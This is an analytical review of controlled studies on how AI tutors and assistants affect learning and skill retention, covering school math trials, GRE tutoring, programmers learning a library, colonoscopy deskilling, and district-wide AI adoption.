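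Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's math. The teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then practiced on a set of problems and took an exam without books or laptops. The practice and the exam both counted toward their grades. The researchers varied only the practice. Some classes had their books and notes, some also had a plain chatbot called GPT Base, and some had a hint-giving version called GPT Tutor. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

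An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes sample prompts. The GPT Base prompt contained the problem and directions to tutor the student through it. But it also included a direction to follow the student's instructions carefully, and students' most common message was "What is the answer?"

The prompt for GPT Tutor was much longer. One problem asked for the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The model received the solution in steps:

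- The original line has a slope of 2/3.
- A parallel line has the same slope.
- The new line is therefore y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), or y = (2/3)x + 13/3.

Teachers also supplied likely mistakes and how the model should respond to them. For instance, if a student said the slope was 2, the model should point out that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope directly. The prompt told the model to ask for the student's work before helping, start with as little information as possible, give more if the student still struggled, and never give the full solution.

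The table shows the average scores, after adjustment for earlier grades and other differences.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48%, but students who used it later scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had no chatbot. The gap was 5.4 points out of 100, or 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.35 SD). GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores.

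### Harm avoided, but no skill gained

This trial is evidence that hints and teachers' notes can prevent a loss, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that a well-designed tutor improves learning. In its 2024 coverage, The Hechinger Report emphasized that students with GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than those who had practiced alone.

The result is also evidence against a sizable gain. The confidence interval for GPT Tutor runs from about −0.11 to +0.08 SD, so even at the top of that range, the average student would have moved only from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. But Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said that they "tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

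Students' impressions did not match these results. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base did harm because students copied its answers. Those answers were often wrong. When the researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes don't seem to explain the harm, because students who had practiced on problems where it reasoned badly did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problems than those who had practiced on problems where it reasoned well. Students also let its arithmetic mistakes through about as often as its reasoning mistakes, though most of them could have caught the bad arithmetic if they had been checking.

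That is probably right, but the same analysis estimated a harm of 3.5 points on a problem that GPT Base always solved correctly, and chance could explain that result. A current model would solve nearly all of these problems, and a student might learn something from reading a correct solution. The fraction experiments are better evidence because their assistant had every correct solution, and people who lost access to it still did worse.

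The laptops don't explain the harm, because the classes with GPT Tutor had them too. It is harder to say which part of GPT Tutor's prompt prevented the harm, because the prompt both gave the model correct solutions and told it to withhold answers. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group whose chatbot was given the correct solutions but would reveal them on request.

The exam was also an easy test of learning because it came straight after the practice and each problem closely resembled a practice problem. A delayed test with less familiar problems might have shown a larger loss from GPT Base, or a benefit from GPT Tutor that didn't appear on this exam.

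### Undergraduates who kept their gains for a week

A plain chatbot helped in another trial. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use an ordinary ChatGPT account. The others could search the web but not use AI. All the students then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again without help.

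| Test | Without AI while learning | Gain with AI | Gain in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 56.3% | 6.7 points | 0.27 |
| A week later | 49.5% | 5.1 points | 0.27 |

The gain shrank in points but not in standard deviations, because scores on the longer test varied less. (Contractor and Reyes reported the first gain as 0.25 SD in a March 2026 version of the paper.) Students who had used AI also later wrote clearer and more relevant essays, though the difference in overall quality could have been due to chance. Students hadn't known about the second test, and only about 5% said they had looked up anything more in the meantime.

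The second test is the better evidence, partly because some students cheated on the first. Proctors' notes and students' own reports showed that about 5% of the students without AI broke the rules during the first test, and that having had AI raised that rate by 12.6 percentage points. Telling students not to use a tool is evidently not enough to prevent its use. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for up to a third of the gain on the first test.

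The difference in what was tested may explain why a plain chatbot helped in Middlebury and harmed in Turkey. In Turkey, the chatbot could do exactly the work that the exam would test. In Middlebury, ChatGPT could write a student's essay, but the tests covered the topic. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information.

Contractor and Reyes also used chat logs to separate students who mostly had AI explain things from those who mostly had it write for them. Those who had it write produced better essays at first, by 0.54 SD, but a week later, without AI, their advantage was 0.02 SD. On the later knowledge test, the estimated gains were 0.29 SD for those who had AI explain and 0.19 SD for those who had it write. These estimates are too uncertain to show that one group learned more than the other, and students chose how to use the AI.

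This trial's biggest limitation is that everyone had the same 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish sooner. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation about AI. Those with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on the task, compared with 5.8 hours for those without it. The group without ChatGPT scored higher on a surprise test 45 days later. AI could therefore help people learn more per hour but still leave them knowing less if it leads them to study for far fewer hours.

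### An AI tutor and a Harvard physics class

Gregory Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, tested an AI tutor against a demanding alternative, his own classes, where students work on problems together and get feedback before he explains anything. MindShift's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes the experiment, which he and his colleagues ran with fewer than 200 students in the fall of 2023.

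In the first week, students were randomly assigned either to attend class or to learn the topic in their dorm with the tutor. The groups swapped for the next topic, so every student learned both ways, and a few unusually able students could not skew the result in the tutor's favor. For both topics, surface tension and fluid flow, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and took less time.

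The tutor had the correct solutions, which it revealed one step at a time, and it encouraged students to try before it showed them anything. Kestin credits these instructions for its success, but the students with the tutor also worked alone and at their own pace, while those in class had to keep up with the group. A third group with a good set of written notes, or with a plain chatbot, would have helped show what the AI contributed.

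The tests came at the start and end of each lesson, so they can't show whether the advantage lasted. "More than twice as much" compares gains from a single lesson, and twice a small gain may still be small. Proctors supervised the AI sessions over Zoom, so the result provides little evidence about students who have to open the tutor on their own.

### LearnLM and human tutors in Britain

The British trial of LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, compared it with human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the math platform Eedi report results for 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered either a prewritten hint about that mistake or a chat with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats, while in others LearnLM drafted them and a person approved, edited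 or replaced each one before the student saw it.

The researchers checked whether students could then answer the same question, and whether they could answer the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic.

| Help | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

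These results show why a test needs unfamiliar problems. On the original question, students tutored by a human or by LearnLM were more than 25 points ahead of students who got a hint. On the next topic, their lead shrank to 4.5 points with a human tutor and 10 points with LearnLM. Most of their lead on the original question came from help with that question.

LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is promising but uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6%.

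The supervisors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with no changes or almost none, and they found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. They stepped in most often to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. An unsupervised LearnLM would have sent those questions, so the trial can't show how well it would have done alone.

### StudentBench and the meaning of "equivalent"

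*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested AI tutors that worked without a supervisor. The researchers work for Handshake, which runs a job platform for students, and they recruited 2,383 people through it to prepare for the GRE, an American graduate school admission exam. Participants took a 27-question math or verbal test. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI models, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos. Afterward, they took a second test with new questions and no help.

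People with an AI tutor improved 6.15 percentage points more than people who watched videos, which amounts to between one and two more correct answers. The AI-tutored group improved 0.58 percentage points less than people with a human tutor.

A small trial can easily miss a large difference between two tutors, so finding a small difference doesn't by itself show that they are equally good. Northcutt and colleagues therefore used an *equivalence test*. They chose 0.25 SD, or 4.09 points, as the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval fell within that distance of zero. The interval ran from −2.18 to +1.03 points, so the AI tutors passed. They also passed for math alone, but not for verbal questions.

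The margin was generous, because human tutoring raised scores by roughly 6.7 points over the videos and an AI tutor could pass while teaching less than half as much. The actual interval is more reassuring, but at its lower end AI tutors would still have taught about a third less than human ones.

The comparison with human tutors also has the same problem as a trial with too few classes, because students who share a tutor share that tutor's strengths and weaknesses. After Northcutt and colleagues accounted for this, the comparison had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, about what you would expect if two or three tutors had supplied most of the information. Adding human tutors would have strengthened the comparison far more than adding students. The finding that AI tutoring beats watching videos doesn't have this problem.

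Cost may matter more to a school than a small difference in learning. Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the cheapest models, cost about 7 cents per session, and the researchers valued an hour with a human tutor at $75. Gemma also narrowly passed the equivalence test on its own, but the researchers tested each model separately without correcting for the chance that one would pass by luck.

The AI tutors in StudentBench had simple prompts, yet they produced a gain that the Turkish hint-giving tutor did not. The different comparison groups probably explain much of this. The Turkish students without AI spent the same time practicing math, while StudentBench participants without a tutor watched unrelated videos. AI tutoring may well have produced a larger gain than an hour of GRE practice with a book too, but StudentBench had no such group.

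### What fifty-two studies have in common

By the end of June 2026, the database that Walker and colleagues used for their Stanford review held 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect. Of these, 42 tested AI tools for students.

The researchers found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they had it do their work, though neither use had consistent results. Students often enjoyed learning with AI more even when they learned no more. The researchers could not identify which features of a tutor matter most, and they found no evidence on whether AI produces long-term gains. Where gains did last, the follow-up tests were only three days to a week later.

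Many of the trials were too small to detect anything but a very large effect, so conflicting results don't always mean that AI works in one place and fails in another. One trial, which compared the coding assistant GitHub Copilot with a human partner, included only 22 programmers.

Only five of the 28 newest studies of tools for students took place in American schools, and most of the 28 involved students beyond high school. Studies of college students who choose to learn about gene editing are a poor guide to how ten-year-olds will use a chatbot for fractions.

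### The studies that never appear

Researchers can also combine many studies into one average. But if disappointing studies stay unpublished, the average will be too high, a problem called *publication bias*.

Suppose an AI tutor really raises scores by 0.1 SD, and 100 teams each test it with 25 students in each group. In groups this small, a gain has to be about 0.55 SD or more to be statistically significant. About five teams will get a gain that large by luck. If only those five publish, a reader will find five successful trials with an average gain of nearly 0.7 SD.

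Statisticians look for signs of publication bias, such as small studies that report much larger effects than big ones, and estimate what the average effect would be if the missing studies had been published. The correction can be large. Wang and Fan combined 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported that it improved learning by 0.867 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to about the 81st percentile. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalyzed their data with such a correction and found no evidence of a benefit.

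*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* pooled 1,840 results from 67 earlier meta-analyses. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect to about a third, 0.196 SD, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.323. The pooled results include older kinds of AI, but studies from before and after 2023 had similar results.

Publication bias isn't evident in every field. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, found weak evidence against publication bias and an average effect of 0.50 SD after correction, with a wide interval from 0.00 to 0.72. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no sign of missing studies, but the average gain in learning was already small, ranging from 0.06 to 0.21 SD depending on which single study the researchers left out.

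Contractor and Reyes more strictly compared their result only with randomized experiments. The 13 they found had an average effect of 0.18 SD. This is close to the corrected figure from the 67 meta-analyses, so a gain of a little under 0.2 SD is a reasonable guess for the average study. That gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

That average is a poor guide to what a particular tutor will do. In the analysis of 67 meta-analyses, a new study's result would probably fall between −1.5 and +1.9 SD, a range that runs from severe harm to very large benefit. Some of this spread comes from real differences between tools, and some from poor studies. Correcting for publication bias can't fix a study that tested students while they still had the AI, because it measured assisted performance.

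## Building skill in people who use AI at work

Most of the people in these trials were students, whose goal is to learn, whereas a company hires a programmer to produce software. If AI produces it sooner, the company gains whether or not the programmer learned anything. Hardly any employers test their employees without AI, so managers see only how well they perform with it. Learning also costs money. If a junior employee spends an extra hour a day working things out alone, the employer pays for that hour now and may lose the employee to a competitor before benefiting from what they learned.

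Employers still have reasons to care whether their employees build skill, mainly because somebody has to check what the AI produces. New employees have usually learned to check work by first doing the simpler tasks themselves, and AI can now do many of those tasks.

### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when programmers use AI on a job they have to learn as they go. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes in total to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones.

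All the programmers had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution to either task. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding Trio's main concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because programmers can easily look up small mistakes in syntax.

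Programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group scored 0.74 SD lower, which puts the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of those who worked without AI. With only 26 people in each group, the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The gap was widest on finding bugs, the skill people most need for checking an AI's code.

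AI saved little time in return. Participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could explain. Some spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think people learned from their mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median programmer with AI, and more of the errors made without AI came from misunderstanding Trio. To fix those, programmers had to work out how Trio handles tasks that are still running, which the quiz covered. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it by varying how many errors people ran into.

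The programmers also took the quiz right after the tasks, earned a flat fee, and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents to do more harm to learning, because these agents can write and test a whole program from one request, which leaves their users even less to do. The experiment can't show whether a programmer with such an agent needs to know Trio at all.

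### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers with AI and sorted nearly all of them by how they used it.

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
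| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. These groups are small, and nobody assigned people to them. Programmers who ask about concepts may already be better at learning a new library.

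People who asked AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything over to it, and those who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. If the pattern holds up, learning on the job may take less time than managers fear. Retyping the AI's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so took longer than those who pasted it and scored about the same.

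### Contests that don't allow AI

Competitive programmers are sometimes tested without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing stops them from using AI when they practice. Some of them reached the finals of two international contests, one for university teams and one for high school students, where supervisors prevent outside help.

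Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in users' practice records: solving more problems on the first attempt, making fewer attempts per problem and rarely resubmitting soon after a failure. Among users who had not reached either final, those who showed these signs one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer points on the site's skill rating, or 6% of the average gain. Among finalists, there was no clear relationship. Among university finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived in 2021, those whose practice had shifted further toward these signs were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.16 more per standard deviation, compared with an average of 4.8.

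Yao's explanation is that people can use AI in place of practice or alongside it, and that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, eliminate those who use it as a replacement. The evidence for this is thin. The difference between finalists and other users is barely statistically significant, and it disappears if Yao excludes quick resubmissions, although it then grows among the newest users. The result for university finalists is based on 67 people who share their scores with teammates. Practice habits had also begun to change before ChatGPT came out, and they differed most on the problems AI handles worst, so these habits may not reflect AI use.

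A record of problems people solved with AI doesn't show whether they could have solved them alone, so an employer who needs to know has to test them without AI. Such a test builds skill only if people practice more because they know it is coming, and Yao's data can't show whether they do.

### Experienced doctors who found fewer growths

People can also lose a skill when they stop using it, which researchers call *deskilling*. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

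*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could measure how doctors performed without it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

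The study included no clinics that never got the AI, so anything else that changed between the fall and the winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were somewhat younger and more often men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but for more than a third of the patients, they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that AI deskills clinicians and found only this study.

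A later trial in Norway didn't find a loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
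|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The apparent lasting gain in their later rate, 36.3%, disappears after adjustment for differences between patients, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a later rate anywhere from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise), so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

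Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps doctors who expect the software to mark growths look less carefully on days when it is off, but recover once they stop using it altogether. That would be a bad habit more than a lost skill, though a missed adenoma is just as serious for the patient either way. A clinic could test this by switching off the AI for several months after regular use and checking whether detection returns to its old level.

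### When ordinary help teaches

Help at work can teach people even if nobody designed it to. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents with an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. With AI, agents resolved about 15% more issues, and novices improved the most. The AI sometimes went down, which let the researchers see how agents worked without it. Yao notes that during these outages, agents who had used the AI still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have kept some of the skill they gained, although speed is only part of good customer service.

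In experiments by Benjamin Lira and colleagues, people who practiced writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters without it than people who had practiced alone, even though they had put in less effort while practicing. People who only saw an example written by AI did about as well as those who had practiced with the tool.

The AI gave both the customer service agents and the people writing cover letters something close to a worked example. An agent who reads a good reply to an angry customer can use it immediately, and will probably meet another angry customer that afternoon. Most of what makes a cover letter good is visible in the text. The code the programmers pasted in was also a worked example, but it doesn't show the mistakes its author avoided, and those who pasted it without asking questions had little reason to study it.

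Other workers kept less of what they gained from AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with practicing patent lawyers. AI improved the lawyers' drafting, but on a later task without it, only senior lawyers did better than a control group. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, although more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need some expertise before they can learn from this kind of help. A junior lawyer, for example, may not be able to tell what makes a draft good.

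Finished work from an AI may be enough to teach people when it shows them plainly what to do next time and they soon have to do the task again. Employers therefore shouldn't assume that AI must hold back answers to teach.

### What an employer can change

An employer can rarely replace an AI assistant with a tutor, because employees would stop using the tutor or find another assistant. But the employer can change when employees see the AI's answer and what they have to do with it. Researchers have tested few of these changes for their effect on learning.

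| Change | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| People give their own judgment before they see the AI's | Accuracy and learning |
| People ask the AI to explain its work | Quiz scores, but only of people who chose to ask |
| People see how much work they hand over | An unassisted test right after practice, on fractions |
| People do some of their work without AI | Detection rates in the Polish clinics, with no comparison group |
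| People explain their work to a mentor | Mentors' opinions |

### Judgment first

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues published the best-known experiment on asking people for their own judgment before showing them an AI's advice. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, advised people on how to make meals healthier. In one version, people had to choose before they saw the advice and could then change their minds. In others, they had to click to see the advice or wait for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice and an explanation appeared immediately, but they also liked them less.

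In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested learning rather than accuracy, also with decisions about food. When people chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, they made better decisions, but the researchers detected no learning. People did learn when the AI gave only an explanation and left the decision to them. Accounting software might, for example, point out that two invoices have the same date and amount, and let the accountant decide whether one is a duplicate.

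Asking workers for their own judgment before they see the AI's may still be worthwhile if the aim is to catch the AI's mistakes. An employer who also wants them to learn probably has to let them reach a conclusion themselves.

### Showing people how they use AI

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to discourage people from asking an AI for answers while keeping those answers freely available. In the experiment, 704 people practiced fractions, either without AI or with an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. Between problems, some people with the assistant saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skill. Some earned points for using less help: 10 for a right answer with no AI help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked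 for the full answer.

The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of a right answer on the unassisted test by about half. For example, if people without the messages got 70% right, people with them would get about 78%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome, which is another reason to doubt that charging people for help does much good.

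A company could easily copy the messages, for instance by telling programmers each week how many tasks they had handed over completely to AI. But doing a job is different from learning fractions, and employees with a deadline may ignore the message. They may also reasonably worry about who else sees it.

### Time without AI

To keep up people's skills, employers could also set aside some work for them to do unaided. Something similar happened at the Polish clinics, where doctors still did about 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without AI after it was introduced. The decline appeared in those unaided colonoscopies. If AI caused the decline, doing almost half of the work unaided was not enough to prevent it.

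The clinics weren't trying to preserve skill, though, and doctors who miss an adenoma usually don't find out. Unaided work should teach more when people learn quickly whether they were right, as programmers do when their code fails. A clinic could give doctors quicker feedback by having a colleague or the AI review recordings of their unaided examinations and show them what they missed.

### Mentors who ask for an explanation

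Junior employees have long learned partly by helping senior ones, and technology can end that without anyone intending it. When surgical robots let the expert surgeon operate from a console, trainees had less to do in the operating room, according to research that Yao cites. AI may also leave junior programmers with fewer chances to learn this way, and economists have started to model the economic cost of losing such apprenticeships.

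Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do at work that they couldn't do before. In 37% of the 331 answers they analyzed, developers described work that had been out of reach. One developer could now work on user interfaces without having had time to learn the usual tools. Choudhuri and colleagues distinguish being able to do such work with AI from having the skill oneself. Developers who stay engaged can build that skill through the work they do with AI, but those who don't may become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge.

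Some of the developers said they learned faster with AI, and one had it create a series of lessons and challenges. These reports are weak evidence because developers were asked only about gains, about 9% of those invited responded, and people are poor judges of their own learning. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down by 19%. Another developer was glad to be able to "learn and troubleshoot without bothering my boss or my peers". Avoiding these interruptions is convenient for everyone, but they are also how a senior colleague discovers what a junior one doesn't understand.

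*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how newcomers' use of AI has changed mentoring in Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with mentors on open source software projects. It draws on the program's private mailing list for mentors and on interviews with 15 mentors and administrators. Mentors used to judge newcomers by their code and proposals, but many no longer trust either. One mentor had accepted an applicant with a good proposal who turned out not to know how to run basic commands.

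Some projects responded with rules about who wrote the code, such as a ban on AI for some tasks. Mentors found these rules nearly impossible to enforce because they can't tell for certain whether AI wrote something. Other projects require newcomers to understand what they submit. A mentor can check this by asking newcomers why they chose their approach and how they tested the code. Xing and colleagues favor this kind of rule because mentors can enforce it and teach the newcomer in the same conversation.

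The questions work better in person or on a call. One mentor who asked newcomers to explain a change got an answer written by AI. The questions also take time volunteers may not have. One mentor estimated that reviews took 20 to 30% longer when newcomers disclosed they had used AI, and one organization left the program because it couldn't keep up with the extra work. Xing and colleagues didn't interview any newcomers or measure what they learned, so the case for asking newcomers to explain their code rests on mentors' experience and on the few programmers who did well on the Trio quiz after asking AI about the code it wrote.

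An employer could test whether explaining AI-written code builds programmers' skill. It could randomly choose half of its new programmers to explain each AI-written change to a colleague before the company uses it, and record how long the explanations take. Three months later, it could give both groups an hour to find bugs in unfamiliar code without AI. The trial would need about 64 people in each group to reliably detect a gain of half a standard deviation. Few companies hire about 128 new programmers at once, so several would have to run the trial together.

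## What happens when whole schools and universities adopt AI

In most trials of AI tutors, a teacher or researcher makes sure that students use the tool roughly as its designers intended. Few schools could do this for every student in every subject. Once a school gives everyone an AI assistant, most students will use it unsupervised, if they use it at all, and they can open a different chatbot on their phones. Schools may therefore not see the gains found in supervised trials.

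### A study assistant that few students opened

The University of Maryland ran a trial before deciding whether to give its AI study assistant to all its students. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered questions using materials the instructor had selected. Students could reach it from the course website. In fall 2025, researchers grouped 30 instructors with others who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half to add the assistant. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates.

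Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with an AI tutor than in other sections of the same course. Students in the sections with the tutor were also active on the course website on fewer days (0.51 SD lower) and took part less in quizzes, discussions and assignments there (0.90 SD lower). When the researchers added courses that they could compare only with similar courses, the gap in grades was 0.29 SD and not statistically significant.

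The assistant is very unlikely to have caused all this directly, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If it harmed only its users, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom of a class of 150. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) argues that a tool hardly anyone used should have had almost no effect, and that readers could reasonably dismiss the results for this reason alone.

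Differences between instructors could explain much of the gap. Instructors usually set the quizzes and award the grades, so one who assigns fewer online activities or grades more strictly changes the results for everyone in the class. With only 15 instructors in each group, chance could easily have put more such instructors in the group with the assistant. If a fifth of the variation in grades came from differences between instructors, the grades of the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 143 independent grades. Students may also have taken an assistant on the course website as permission to use ChatGPT for their assignments.

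The trial also provides almost no evidence about AI that holds back answers. The assistant answered directly by default. Instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students toward an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the semester. Of students' requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. A university that wants its assistant to tutor should make tutoring mode the default.

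The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, said, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has not yet made the assistant more widely available.

### Nearly 27,000 students in one Chinese county

Students can use AI even if their school hasn't adopted it. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China, who chose their own chatbots, most often Doubao and DeepSeek. In June 2025, the students reported the month they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then, up from almost none in 2022. The local education bureau supplied up to 30 months of data for each student, including monthly closed-book exam scores, weekly homework scores and time spent on homework.

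Nobody randomly assigned these students to use AI, so the researchers used a method called *difference-in-differences*. It compares how much users' scores changed after they started with how much other students' scores changed over the same period:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Suppose the users' average falls from 100 to 83, while the non-users' average rises from 100 to 103 because the later exam was easier. The estimated effect of AI is −17 − 3, or −20. The method assumes that without AI, the users' scores would have changed by as much as the non-users' did. In the county, the two groups had almost identical scores before the users started using AI, and those scores had moved together for months. This supports the assumption but can't prove it.

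The table shows the estimated effects once they had fully developed. The percentages are relative to the average score of students who had not started using AI.

| Outcome | Effect of starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 19 minutes less, from about 64 |
| Monthly exams | −20% |
| High school entrance exam | −24% |
| College entrance exam | −18% |

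Monthly exam scores took about six months to fall this far, and entrance exam scores took about two years. Entrance exams cover several years of material, so students who had started using AI only recently had learned most of it without AI. A trial of a few weeks would miss a loss that builds up this slowly.

### Why homework scores rose while exam scores fell

Most of the users seem to have had AI do their homework. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their assignments in under 50 minutes on average, faster than the fastest non-users. Their homework scores were about what you would expect from a chatbot, but they did very badly on exams. Their homework no longer gave them practice at recalling and applying what they had learned in class.

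Students who had AI do their weekend homework saved only two to three hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their total study time, which seems too little to explain a 20% drop in exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students learn more from an hour of practice questions than from an hour of most other study, and that those who skip the practice also learn less from the next lesson. The students may also have used AI for other schoolwork.

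The remaining long-term users spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment. They got better homework scores than non-users who spent the same time, but about the same exam scores. The higher homework scores suggest they were probably using AI for homework. They had also been average students before they started using AI, so the researchers conclude that AI didn't make their study time less productive.

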